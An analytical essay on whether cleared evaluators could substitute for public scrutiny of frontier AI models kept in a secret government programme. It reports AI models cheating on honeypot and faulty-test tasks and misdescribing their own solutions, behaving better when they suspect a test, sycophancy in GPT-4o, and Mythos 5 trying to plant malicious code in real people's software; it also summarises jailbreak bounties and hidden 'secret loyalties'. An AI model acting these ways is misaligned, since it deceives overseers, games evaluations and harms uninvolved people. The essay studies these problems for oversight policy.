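# Whether cleared evaluators and red teams could replace public access to frontier AI models

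## A secret AI programme and the people who might check it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Private companies build nearly all of them, and most reach the public within months of being trained. People use them through a chat product, through a programming interface that lets other software send requests to the model, or by downloading the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Public access means that people outside the developer and the government can use and study a model in any of these ways. Much of what is known about the faults of AI models comes from public access, because academics, security companies and ordinary users keep finding problems that the developer missed.

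A secret AI programme is a government-run or government-controlled effort to build frontier AI whose models and results the government classifies. Such a programme would shut out the public. The United States has no publicly known programme of this kind, but several people have proposed or predicted one. A common answer to the loss of outside scrutiny is to let in a smaller number of outsiders who hold security clearances. Whether they could do the public's job depends on details of access, staffing and authority that the proposals mostly leave open.

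### Who has proposed a secret programme

The best-known call came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China. The commission used the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) to ask Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It wants Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*,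 noted that the report gave no specific investment strategy.

The commission did not recommend secrecy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would be done through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. His precedents were the Manhattan Project, which was secret, and the Apollo programme, which NASA showed on live television. So the commission's plan would suit an open programme about as well as a secret one.

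The idea of a secret programme comes chiefly from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published a 165-page monograph called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location and work in a SCIF (a sensitive compartmented information facility, a sealed room or building where US agencies handle their most closely held material). They would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to quit. Aschenbrenner expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, or a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud providers and the government, so the companies would not need to change ownership. He presents all this as a forecast and says he is not arguing that it should happen, though he also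 calls the project "the only sane one" among the options.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines the same scenario without endorsing it and identifies a possible legal route to it. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and direct the supply of materials and services. On a literal reading, that power could give a government project so much of the country's computing capacity that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether the Act would allow this without the involvement of Congress or the courts.

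The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, judges that the United States is not close to formal nationalisation. It expects government control to tighten gradually. The government would first gain visibility into new models, then a say over their release, and would later set up classified development streams and secure facilities for selected models. That last stage would already count as a secret programme, even if the labs remained privately owned. Some of the arrangements already exist. Executive Order 14409 provides for partly classified testing of any "covered frontier model", meaning one that the National Security Agency (NSA) finds to exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability.

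Government control and secrecy are separate choices, however. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page advertises the Genesis Mission, which joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories to apply AI to science. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning failed AI companies into national laboratories under democratic control. A government could own a frontier model and still let the public use it, so the case for closing it off has to rest on security.

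### The security case against public access

Theft is the most obvious worry. A model's weights can run to terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access to the file can easily copy it and have a working model without paying to train it. In *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hastings-Woodhouse describes five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND. The lowest keeps out hobbyists, while the highest must withstand state espionage services with a thousand or more staff. Over several years, a single operation by such a service can involve attacking the network, recruiting an employee, tampering with hardware before delivery and reading a building's power use for clues to the model's design. The article also cites RAND's finding that stopping such an attacker may be impossible without government help.

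Rivals can copy some of a model's capabilities if the public can send it questions, even when the model is kept in a secure building. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects its answers and trains a smaller model to imitate them. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model this way. Researchers have also recovered parts of an OpenAI model's internals just by querying it through its programming interface. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody can extract its weights. In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation is an argument against public access in particular, since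 it takes accounts and patience but no break-in. It is harder to say how much ending public access would slow China, because the USCC's own 2024 report credits Chinese developers with some ability to innovate around American controls.

Misuse would remain a danger even if no rival state existed. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) criticises comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, but one difference it cites supports restriction. Bombs were never released to the public, whereas a released model goes to millions of people, some of whom may want help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. Companies already act on this worry. In 2026 Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release because of its offensive hacking capabilities, and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argues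 that in doing so Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That seems right, but Anthropic announced the model and described what it could do, so the episode is a precedent for restricted access more than for secrecy.

Rivals can also learn from what is published. Aschenbrenner worries about the theft of "algorithmic breakthroughs" as much as the theft of weights, and a published paper gives rivals such a breakthrough without any theft. Evaluations can leak information too. Attackers learn where to look from a report that a model found a way into a certain kind of industrial controller, and even a bare statement that some training method worked saves a competitor the work of finding out. As a historical parallel, Aschenbrenner cites the physicist Leo Szilard, whose colleagues mocked his early appeals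 for secrecy about nuclear research but later agreed with him.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) questions whether a closed, centralised programme would be safer from spies. It grants that a single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the state's resources. But the project would also be a much more tempting target, and might draw heavier attacks before its defences were ready. If it grew large enough, its staff and buildings could offer spies more ways in than several smaller companies do now. Forethought's researchers do not know whether security would be better or worse overall. They are more confident that centralising development would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Their worst case is a "secret loyalty", a hidden disposition in a model to serve some person or faction, which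 insiders could install more easily if few independent experts were able to find it. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has made a related argument against training such systems in secret.

These arguments justify different restrictions on access. The risk of theft is a reason to lock up the weights, and Nevo points out that most work in an AI company does not need direct access to them. Distillation and misuse are reasons to keep millions of strangers from querying the model, but much weaker reasons to exclude fifty vetted testers at terminals with no outside connection. Only the worry about published results applies fully to the testers, because it covers whatever they write down. The security case for excluding the public is therefore much stronger than the case for excluding a small group of evaluators, which is why a substitute for public access is worth considering.

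### What a security clearance does not open

A security clearance is an official finding that the government may trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. The levels in the United States are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Two further rules limit what even someone with a Top Secret clearance can see. Need-to-know restricts a cleared person to the information their task requires. A compartment is a closed subset of classified information that needs separate permission on top of a clearance.

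A secret programme might hire a specialist in industrial control software, who holds a Top Secret clearance, to find out whether a classified model could help someone attack a water-treatment plant. On her second day, the model might refuse a request but carry it out when she reworded it. She might then suspect that engineers had trained it to refuse shortly before handing it over, using a narrow set of phrasings. If so, her first day's scores would be too low, because they count refusals as inability. The training log would settle the question, because it records what data the model learned from, what the engineers rewarded and when they intervened.

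The evaluator is not allowed to see the training log. Her clearance is high enough, but the programme manager reads her task as measuring what the model can do, which excludes the history of its training. Even if she persuades the manager, the log is held in a separate compartment because it reveals training methods that are among the secrets the programme most wants to keep from China. She then needs permission from whoever controls that compartment, and until she gets it, a colleague who has read the log is not allowed to tell her what is in it. Without that information, her report will describe the problem she found but only guess at its cause.

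Need-to-know rules sensibly limit what one spy or angry employee can take. Los Alamos kept its working groups apart for the same reason. After Edward Snowden took files from the NSA in 2013, the agency also began requiring two authorised people to sign off on sensitive tasks, according to AI Frontiers. But need-to-know works best when somebody can say in advance what a task requires, and an evaluator looking for unknown faults often cannot.

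The public does not see training logs either. A researcher who tests a commercial model through its programming interface knows no more than the imagined specialist about how the engineers produced a refusal, and has no manager to appeal to. People who download a model's weights can examine its internals, but the developer keeps the logs. A cleared evaluator with the right permissions could therefore see more than any outsider sees today.

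### The proposed substitutes

A cleared evaluator is anyone with a security clearance who tests a classified model, regardless of employer. Proposals to replace public scrutiny draw on three groups of these evaluators.

Cleared third parties would be evaluators employed by neither the developer nor the body that runs the programme, such as testing company or university staff who obtain clearances to do this work.

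National-laboratory staff would come from institutions such as Los Alamos. Most of these laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which a university, a non-profit organisation or a company operates for a US government sponsor under long-term contract. Some of the laboratories already run user facilities, which outside researchers may use once reviewers have approved their proposals.

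Red teams inside a compartment would be part of the programme. Their job would be to find faults by attacking the model or the arguments for its safety. They would have the permissions that the imagined specialist lacked.

The government also has its own body for testing frontier models, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All of these people could draw on classified intelligence, which the public never has. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI lists access to such intelligence among the federal government's capabilities that no private company can replicate. An evaluator who knows which pathogens a hostile laboratory is working on, or which flaws a foreign intelligence service is exploiting, can ask a model questions that would not occur to an outsider.

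### Comparable in what respect, and with what?

The narrowest measure of "comparable scrutiny" is the miss rate, the share of a model's serious faults that its evaluators fail to find. A low miss rate would be valuable, but public access also lets people with no stake in a model check its developer's claims, and it puts pressure on the developer to fix the faults they find. A cleared team might find nearly every fault and still be an inadequate substitute if it reported only to an official who wanted the model deployed quickly.

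The choice of baseline matters as much. To determine whether a cleared team replaces the scrutiny lost to secrecy, evaluators have to compare its scrutiny with what the same model would have received if outsiders could have used it, whether through a full public release or a restricted one like that of Mythos. A defender of the programme will naturally prefer to compare it with a secret programme that has no outside evaluators, but almost any cleared team is an improvement on that, so the comparison can't show whether the team replaces what was lost.

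Hastings-Woodhouse points out that catastrophic risks could arise during training or while a developer uses a model internally, when the public has no access to commercial models either. Secrecy therefore removes little public scrutiny at those stages, and cleared evaluators who started work before training ended would add a check that most released models never get from outsiders. The loss of scrutiny begins when a company would have released the model, and it grows for as long as the government keeps using the model and the public cannot.

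## What public access to AI models finds, checks and changes

When a company releases a model, outsiders find faults in it, check the company's claims about it, use it for safety research and press the company to fix problems. A cleared team might do some of this well and the rest hardly at all. Given enough time with the model, it can search for faults, for example, but it can put little pressure on anyone if its findings never leave the programme.

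### Finding faults

Anthropic invited a private group, and then the public in February 2025, to try to break the same kind of safeguard. It uses classifiers to filter what a user sends to the model and what the model sends back. Both groups looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the filters for every forbidden question on a list. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of both tests.

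| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Independent testers invited by Anthropic | Anyone |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Time spent | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top reward | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| System under attack | Prototype | Updated version |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One |

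Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days of the public test, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline.

This result is weak evidence that the public is better at attacking such systems than the earlier testers, partly because the two groups attacked different versions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so Anthropic rebuilt it before opening it to the public. Its automated tests rated the two versions about equally robust, though a filter that blocks more of everything may still be harder for a person to get past. The public also had an easier list, with eight questions instead of ten. Finally, there was only one success. If successes came at the same rate per hour in both tests, a single success would fall in the public test about 55% of the time, because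 the public put in 3,700 of the 6,700 hours. Chance could therefore easily explain the difference in outcome.

The two tests show that a clean result from a closed group can mean little. Participants in the private test spent 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak, which could easily have been taken as evidence that nobody would find one for this kind of filter in a reasonable time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) also criticised the private test for counting only universal jailbreaks as failures. A method that worked on some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap.

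Small expert groups can be very good at finding ways past a model's safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's red-teamers got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. Those hours can't be compared with the 3,700 that the public spent on Anthropic's filters, because the systems were different. But a cleared red team could probably do well against safeguards, where everyone knows in advance what a failure would look like.

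A fault that was harder to anticipate appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the product, made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. The company's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. The small share of users who received the update in a trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and launched the update.

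OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, so people had a very large number of ordinary conversations with it that weekend. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had alerted OpenAI to the problem, which its tests had missed. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

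OpenAI's expert testers had been uneasy about the update, so mass use may not have been the only way to catch this problem. OpenAI now says it should have paid closer attention to the testers. A cleared panel with the authority to delay a launch might have stopped the update because of similar concerns, but OpenAI would have overruled a panel without that authority, as it did its testers. The approval of users in the trial made matters worse, because it was the main reason for going ahead. A secret programme could repeat the mistake on a smaller scale if it judged a model by how much the officials using it liked its answers.

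Neither episode shows how many faults a government team would miss. Faults that outsiders find in a model after a government team has tested it would be better evidence.

### Checking the developer's claims

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, which describes the model and reports the developer's own safety tests. People outside the company can compare the card's claims with the model's behaviour, or just read the card critically.

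In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 within days of its release in November 2026. The tests were a set of honeypots, which are tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in about 10% of attempts overall and almost never on most of the tasks. The next most honest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. The researcher briefly wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem and the few recorded cheats were grading errors. But a closer look at those cases showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, stating numbers that differed from those in its code.

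The researcher, peralice, then took a task on which the model did cheat and added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. So at least some of the new model's good conduct depended on whether it had been told that it was in a test. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days, and changed the post's title after a reader's comment raised doubts about it. Outsiders who check a developer can also be wrong, but when they publish their work, others can correct it quickly.

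cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, needed no access to a model at all. The post examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that Anthropic introduced alongside Fable 5.2. Anthropic had used tools that examine a model's internal activity to look for signs that the model was treating an audit as a test and letting this shape a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. A reader therefore can't tell how far to discount the good results. A secret programme would take away both the model and the card.

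But public checks have serious gaps, because an outsider usually cannot learn the precise conditions of a developer's test or whether the developer left out an unfavourable result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that most outside assessments rely on public products and information, and call these assessments "valuable but insufficient". They want independent auditors to get confidential records, details of training and interviews with staff.

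Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems belonging to other organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, staff came across a set that the first search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity. The public could not have found the fourth incident, because the transcripts were private. An outside evaluator's request was enough to expose the gap in the first search, and a secret programme could arrange for such requests.

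### Research that nobody commissioned

Outsiders also use released models to study questions that go beyond any single product. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision) learn to cheat from one another. Its only author, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid wrote down the design and planned analysis before each experiment, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

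Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the faulty test and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Making the code pass anyway was reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In most of the experiments, agents could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted, usually labelled to show whether the system had accepted it.

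When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate's work had appeared in the record. Vaid traced this increase to that statement. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed the record's description of it. Adding a line that auditors had later overturned the acceptance reduced the share of agents who copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them went on to cheat. Warnings from an honest agent helped much more if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had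 already accepted.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The results are limited because about four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect also varied between companies' models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, the study gives evaluators a reason to test agents in groups, since a model that behaves well alone may behave badly when it can see a teammate's work.

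Vaid used the commercial models through programming interfaces open to any customer, and could compare OpenAI's models with one of Anthropic's. Vaid also tested two models with downloadable weights, which ran on a single graphics card. In one of these, Vaid measured internal activity and found that an accepted cheat in the record produced activity partly like that produced by explicit permission to cheat. The measurement was rough, and the uncertainty ranges for accepted and unlabelled cheats overlapped.

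A cleared team could run all of these experiments on a secret model, and could examine its internals more thoroughly than Vaid could examine a commercial one's. But somebody would first have to think of the question and persuade a manager that it fell within the team's task. Vaid's hypothesis came from social psychology studies of how people follow rules less when they see others break them with approval. A small team of security specialists might not have thought of it, and people with similar training tend to miss the same faults. The secret programme could use the idea only because Vaid published it, and would have to test whether the result held for its own model without help from outside researchers.

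### Pressure to respond

OpenAI's handling of the sycophancy problem also shows that, once a fault is public, criticism can lead a developer to disclose more and promise changes. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and promised better training and more guardrails. Willison criticised it as "relatively thin". On 2 May 2025 OpenAI published a much longer account, which described how it trains and tests its updates and admitted that it had launched this one despite some testers' doubts. OpenAI also promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

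OpenAI published the fuller account after the criticism, but it may have planned to do so anyway, and it had already withdrawn the update by then. Still, the company had good reasons to respond quickly, because its customers had seen the problem themselves and it was competing for their business. The fault was also easy to reverse, since the earlier version was ready to restore. Public pressure might achieve less if a fix required months of retraining.

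Pressure from users does not always make a model safer. OpenAI suspected that one cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

In a secret programme, the users would work for the government and would break the law by complaining publicly about a classified model. Evaluators could make the same criticisms as Willison, but whether anyone had to respond would depend on who received the report and what powers the evaluators had.

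### Models that suspect a test

Ordinary use is becoming more valuable because recent models increasingly consider whether they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one test before release, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The technical report behind that summary, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make a model's misconduct detectable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

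A model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving differently, but if it does behave differently, the test can be badly misleading. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it believes it is in a test and 34% of the time otherwise, as Fable 5.2 did with and without the added sentence. If it believes it is in a test on 96% of runs, evaluators will measure a cheating rate of about 8% (0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34%), while the rate in real work could be four times as high. This is only an illustration, because the 96% figure and the cheating rates come from different models and different tests. It may also understate the gap, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test in some of the runs without the added sentence.

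Running the same test more times makes the 8% more precise but does not correct this kind of error. Ordinary use helps because real requests contain fewer of the signs that identify a test. A model can still mistake a real request for a test, but people make so many requests that unusual behaviour has many chances to appear.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers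 advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that nothing is real.

Newer models behaved better in the replays, but AISI, the evaluator, and Anthropic, the developer, disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that training may have improved or the models may have become better at noticing the test. Both organizations had studied the incident closely, but they could not settle whether the improvement was real. They published their analyses, so other researchers can now work on the question.

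Cleared evaluators would have one advantage here if they could examine a model's internal activity, which nobody can do through a chat product. Anthropic got its 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 this way. With the same tools, evaluators could estimate how often a secret model recognizes that it is being tested, even when it writes nothing about it. They would then know how far to distrust the model's scores, but not how it behaves when it believes its actions have real effects.

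### Kokotajlo's case for ten thousand researchers

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo makes the fullest argument that a small group cannot do this work. His argument concerns alignment, which is whether an AI system has the goals and limits its developers intended.

1. There is a good chance that someone will train AGI before the end of the decade, and whoever does will probably keep it secret for months. Kokotajlo guesses that companies already have new capabilities three to nine months before they announce them. The leaders of an AGI project would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down, so they would want to hold out for longer.
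2. Secrecy would leave only a few dozen people responsible for making the newest systems trustworthy and finding out whether they were. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in many outside experts, because each could leak.
3. Some alignment failures lead a system to hide the failure from the people who could correct it. In hurried development, a few of these are likely. Once a system is more capable than its makers and has wide permissions, a single one could be catastrophic.
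4. The most likely result is therefore a misaligned system that the small group believes to be aligned.
5. Secrecy would buy less security than its defenders suppose. Rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and China's government would probably learn what was happening through spying. The Manhattan Project, in Kokotajlo's comparison, kept its work from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

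Under the proposed remedy, developers would give at least ten thousand outside researchers heavily monitored API access to every model still in use inside the company, but would not release the weights. They would also publish a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the system does not endanger the public) and let employees criticise it openly. Kokotajlo expects this to bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to studying the models and their safety cases. A second aim is to make it harder for a tiny group to use AGI to seize power.

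The lower end of that estimate, a tenfold increase, is easy to reach. If ten thousand outsiders each spent a little over an hour and a half a week on the models, their combined effort would equal that of 400 full-time staff, ten times that of a full-time inside team of forty. A thousandfold increase would take 40,000 people working full time, so the upper end assumes either a very small inside team or a great deal of help from people who only read the safety case. Findings also do not grow in proportion to effort, particularly if the newcomers think much like the insiders.

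The inference that a small team will be mistaken is weaker than the arithmetic. A few dozen well-chosen people with full access to training records might catch a deception that thousands with only a programming interface would miss. Kokotajlo does not claim certainty, and concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, though it would hear from more people. The argument does show that merely clearing a few outsiders would leave the basic situation unchanged. Adding twenty cleared evaluators to forty insiders would increase the effort by half, and their reports would go to the same officials.

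METR supports part of this view. In January 2025, it argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that relying on closed-door tests by a few chosen organisations ignores the benefits of openness. METR is itself one of those organisations. It accepted that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and did not ask companies to reveal everything. It wanted them to disclose dangerous capabilities and their rules for deciding when to continue, and to protect whistleblowers better. A secret programme could adopt some of these measures without letting anyone use the model.

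The main objection to admitting ten thousand researchers is misuse. A researcher looking for dangerous capabilities often needs a version of the model without its usual refusals, and so does someone who wants help with a weapon. Their requests may also look alike, which makes monitoring difficult. Supporters of wide access can answer that ten thousand identified people are far easier to monitor than the general public. A developer could limit how much each researcher uses the model, run automatic filters over the conversations and have people read a small sample. Anthropic's public test suggests that filters alone would not be enough, since one participant got past its filters within a week.

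Those controls seem adequate for most kinds of research. They protect much less well against biological weapons, where a single success could matter enormously, and against a state that recruits a few of the researchers. Ten thousand accounts would also give rivals more chances to copy a model's abilities through its answers. Kokotajlo acknowledges that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks project leaders will exaggerate this problem. That may be right about China, which has a large espionage service. It is less convincing about rival American companies, which would learn a lot from seeing what a competitor had achieved.

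Public access may bring less scrutiny than the number of users implies, because most people use ChatGPT to get help with something, not to look for faults. When Anthropic invited anyone to attack its filters for cash prizes, it counted 339 participants. That figure matches the number who passed the first question, so it probably omits people who tried and failed to pass it. Even so, the determined searchers were a tiny group compared with the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

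A substitute for public access might therefore need only hundreds or a few thousand capable testers to match the public's deliberate search for faults. Other users reveal faults such as sycophancy without looking for them, because they bring their own problems to the model in circumstances that nobody designed. In a secret programme, engineers, analysts and officials would also put the model to some ordinary use, and evaluators could study the records. But there would be far fewer of these users than members of the public, and they would bring a much narrower range of problems.

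## Choosing the evaluators: agencies, contractors, laboratories and red teams

No existing organisation has all the skills, clearances and independence needed to replace public scrutiny. The NSA, for example, has many cleared staff who understand hacking, but many of the experts on whether a model is honest have never held a clearance. A secret programme would have to combine several groups, and its organisers could choose them sensibly only after deciding which faults they most wanted to find.

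| Candidate | Employer | Clearances | Main skill | Record with frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Defense Department | Staff hold them | Hacking and network defence | Judges models' cyber capability under Executive Order 14409 and experiments with Mythos |
| CAISI | Commerce Department | Can test in classified settings, with help from other agencies | Measurement and coordination | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
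| Defence FFRDCs | Universities and non-profits under contract | Many staff hold them | Cybersecurity and engineering | AI and cybersecurity projects for government agencies |
| National-laboratory staff | Contractors to the Energy Department | Weapons scientists hold them | Nuclear and other weapons science | Joint work on nuclear risks with Anthropic |
| METR and similar bodies | Independent non-profits | Most staff would need new ones | Agents' behaviour and developers' evidence | Tests of commercial models and reviews of developers' claims |
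| Programme's own red team | The programme | All, including compartments | Knowledge of the model and its training | Company red teams are the nearest comparison |

The table lists the national laboratories separately from the defence FFRDCs because their weapons scientists know things that engineers at the defence centres mostly do not.

### The scheme under Executive Order 14409

The United States has begun to set up a partly classified scheme for testing private companies' models. Its legal basis is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to design the scheme.

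1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how much a model can do in cyber operations. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
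3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The arrangement must protect the developer's secrets and guard against misuse by insiders.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
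6. A final clause says that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The wording of the second step is ambiguous. Under a strict reading, the NSA's director only sets the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* takes the step to mean that the director also decides which models have crossed the threshold.

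An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, and White House adviser David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases. A secret programme would have no public launch to delay, so its evaluators could have much longer, unless officials wanted to use the model quickly.

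Developers can decline to join the programme but, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out on X, they cannot decline to be labelled. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to identify the risks. In August 2026 the White House told developers that the scheme would leave out models with downloadable weights. This omission matters less for scrutiny after release, when anyone can test such a model, but by then the developer cannot withdraw it.

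The scheme is a poor guide to how well cleared evaluators could replace the public, because it was not designed to do so. Most of the models it covers will reach outside users eventually, and the order concerns only cyber capability. Benchmarks are well suited to checking whether a model has passed a threshold that has already been defined. They would not have caught the sycophancy in GPT-4o, since nobody had written a test for it. The trusted partners might notice unexpected faults while using a model for their own work, but their role is to protect hospitals, banks and power companies, and the order does not require them to evaluate the model.

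It is also unclear how much of the scheme is working. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all the models on the market, but he named no participating company. Defense One said his remarks did not establish that the early-access programme was fully operational. The framework was still not public in mid-October, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner's title describes it as a "de facto" licensing system, despite the clause ruling out licensing.

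On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office among the members. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

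The announcement gave the force no role in testing models. The force could still influence the scheme, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Bessent's department shares responsibility for carrying out the order. But anyone seeking evaluators would have to turn to the agencies themselves.

### What the NSA would bring

The NSA's main advantage is that it knows how skilled attackers work. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend American ones, so they can judge whether a model's attack would succeed against a well-defended target. They may also know of unpublished software flaws. If a model finds one of these without help, they can recognise it as real and serious, while an outside tester might spend weeks confirming it.

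The NSA is also a customer. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the agency already uses versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This gives the agency good practice at getting the most out of a model. But people who want a powerful hacking tool may care less about faults that do not affect hacking, and an agency waiting to use a model has a reason to want the testing finished. The order also has the NSA set the standard by which it judges a model, which makes an outside check more important.

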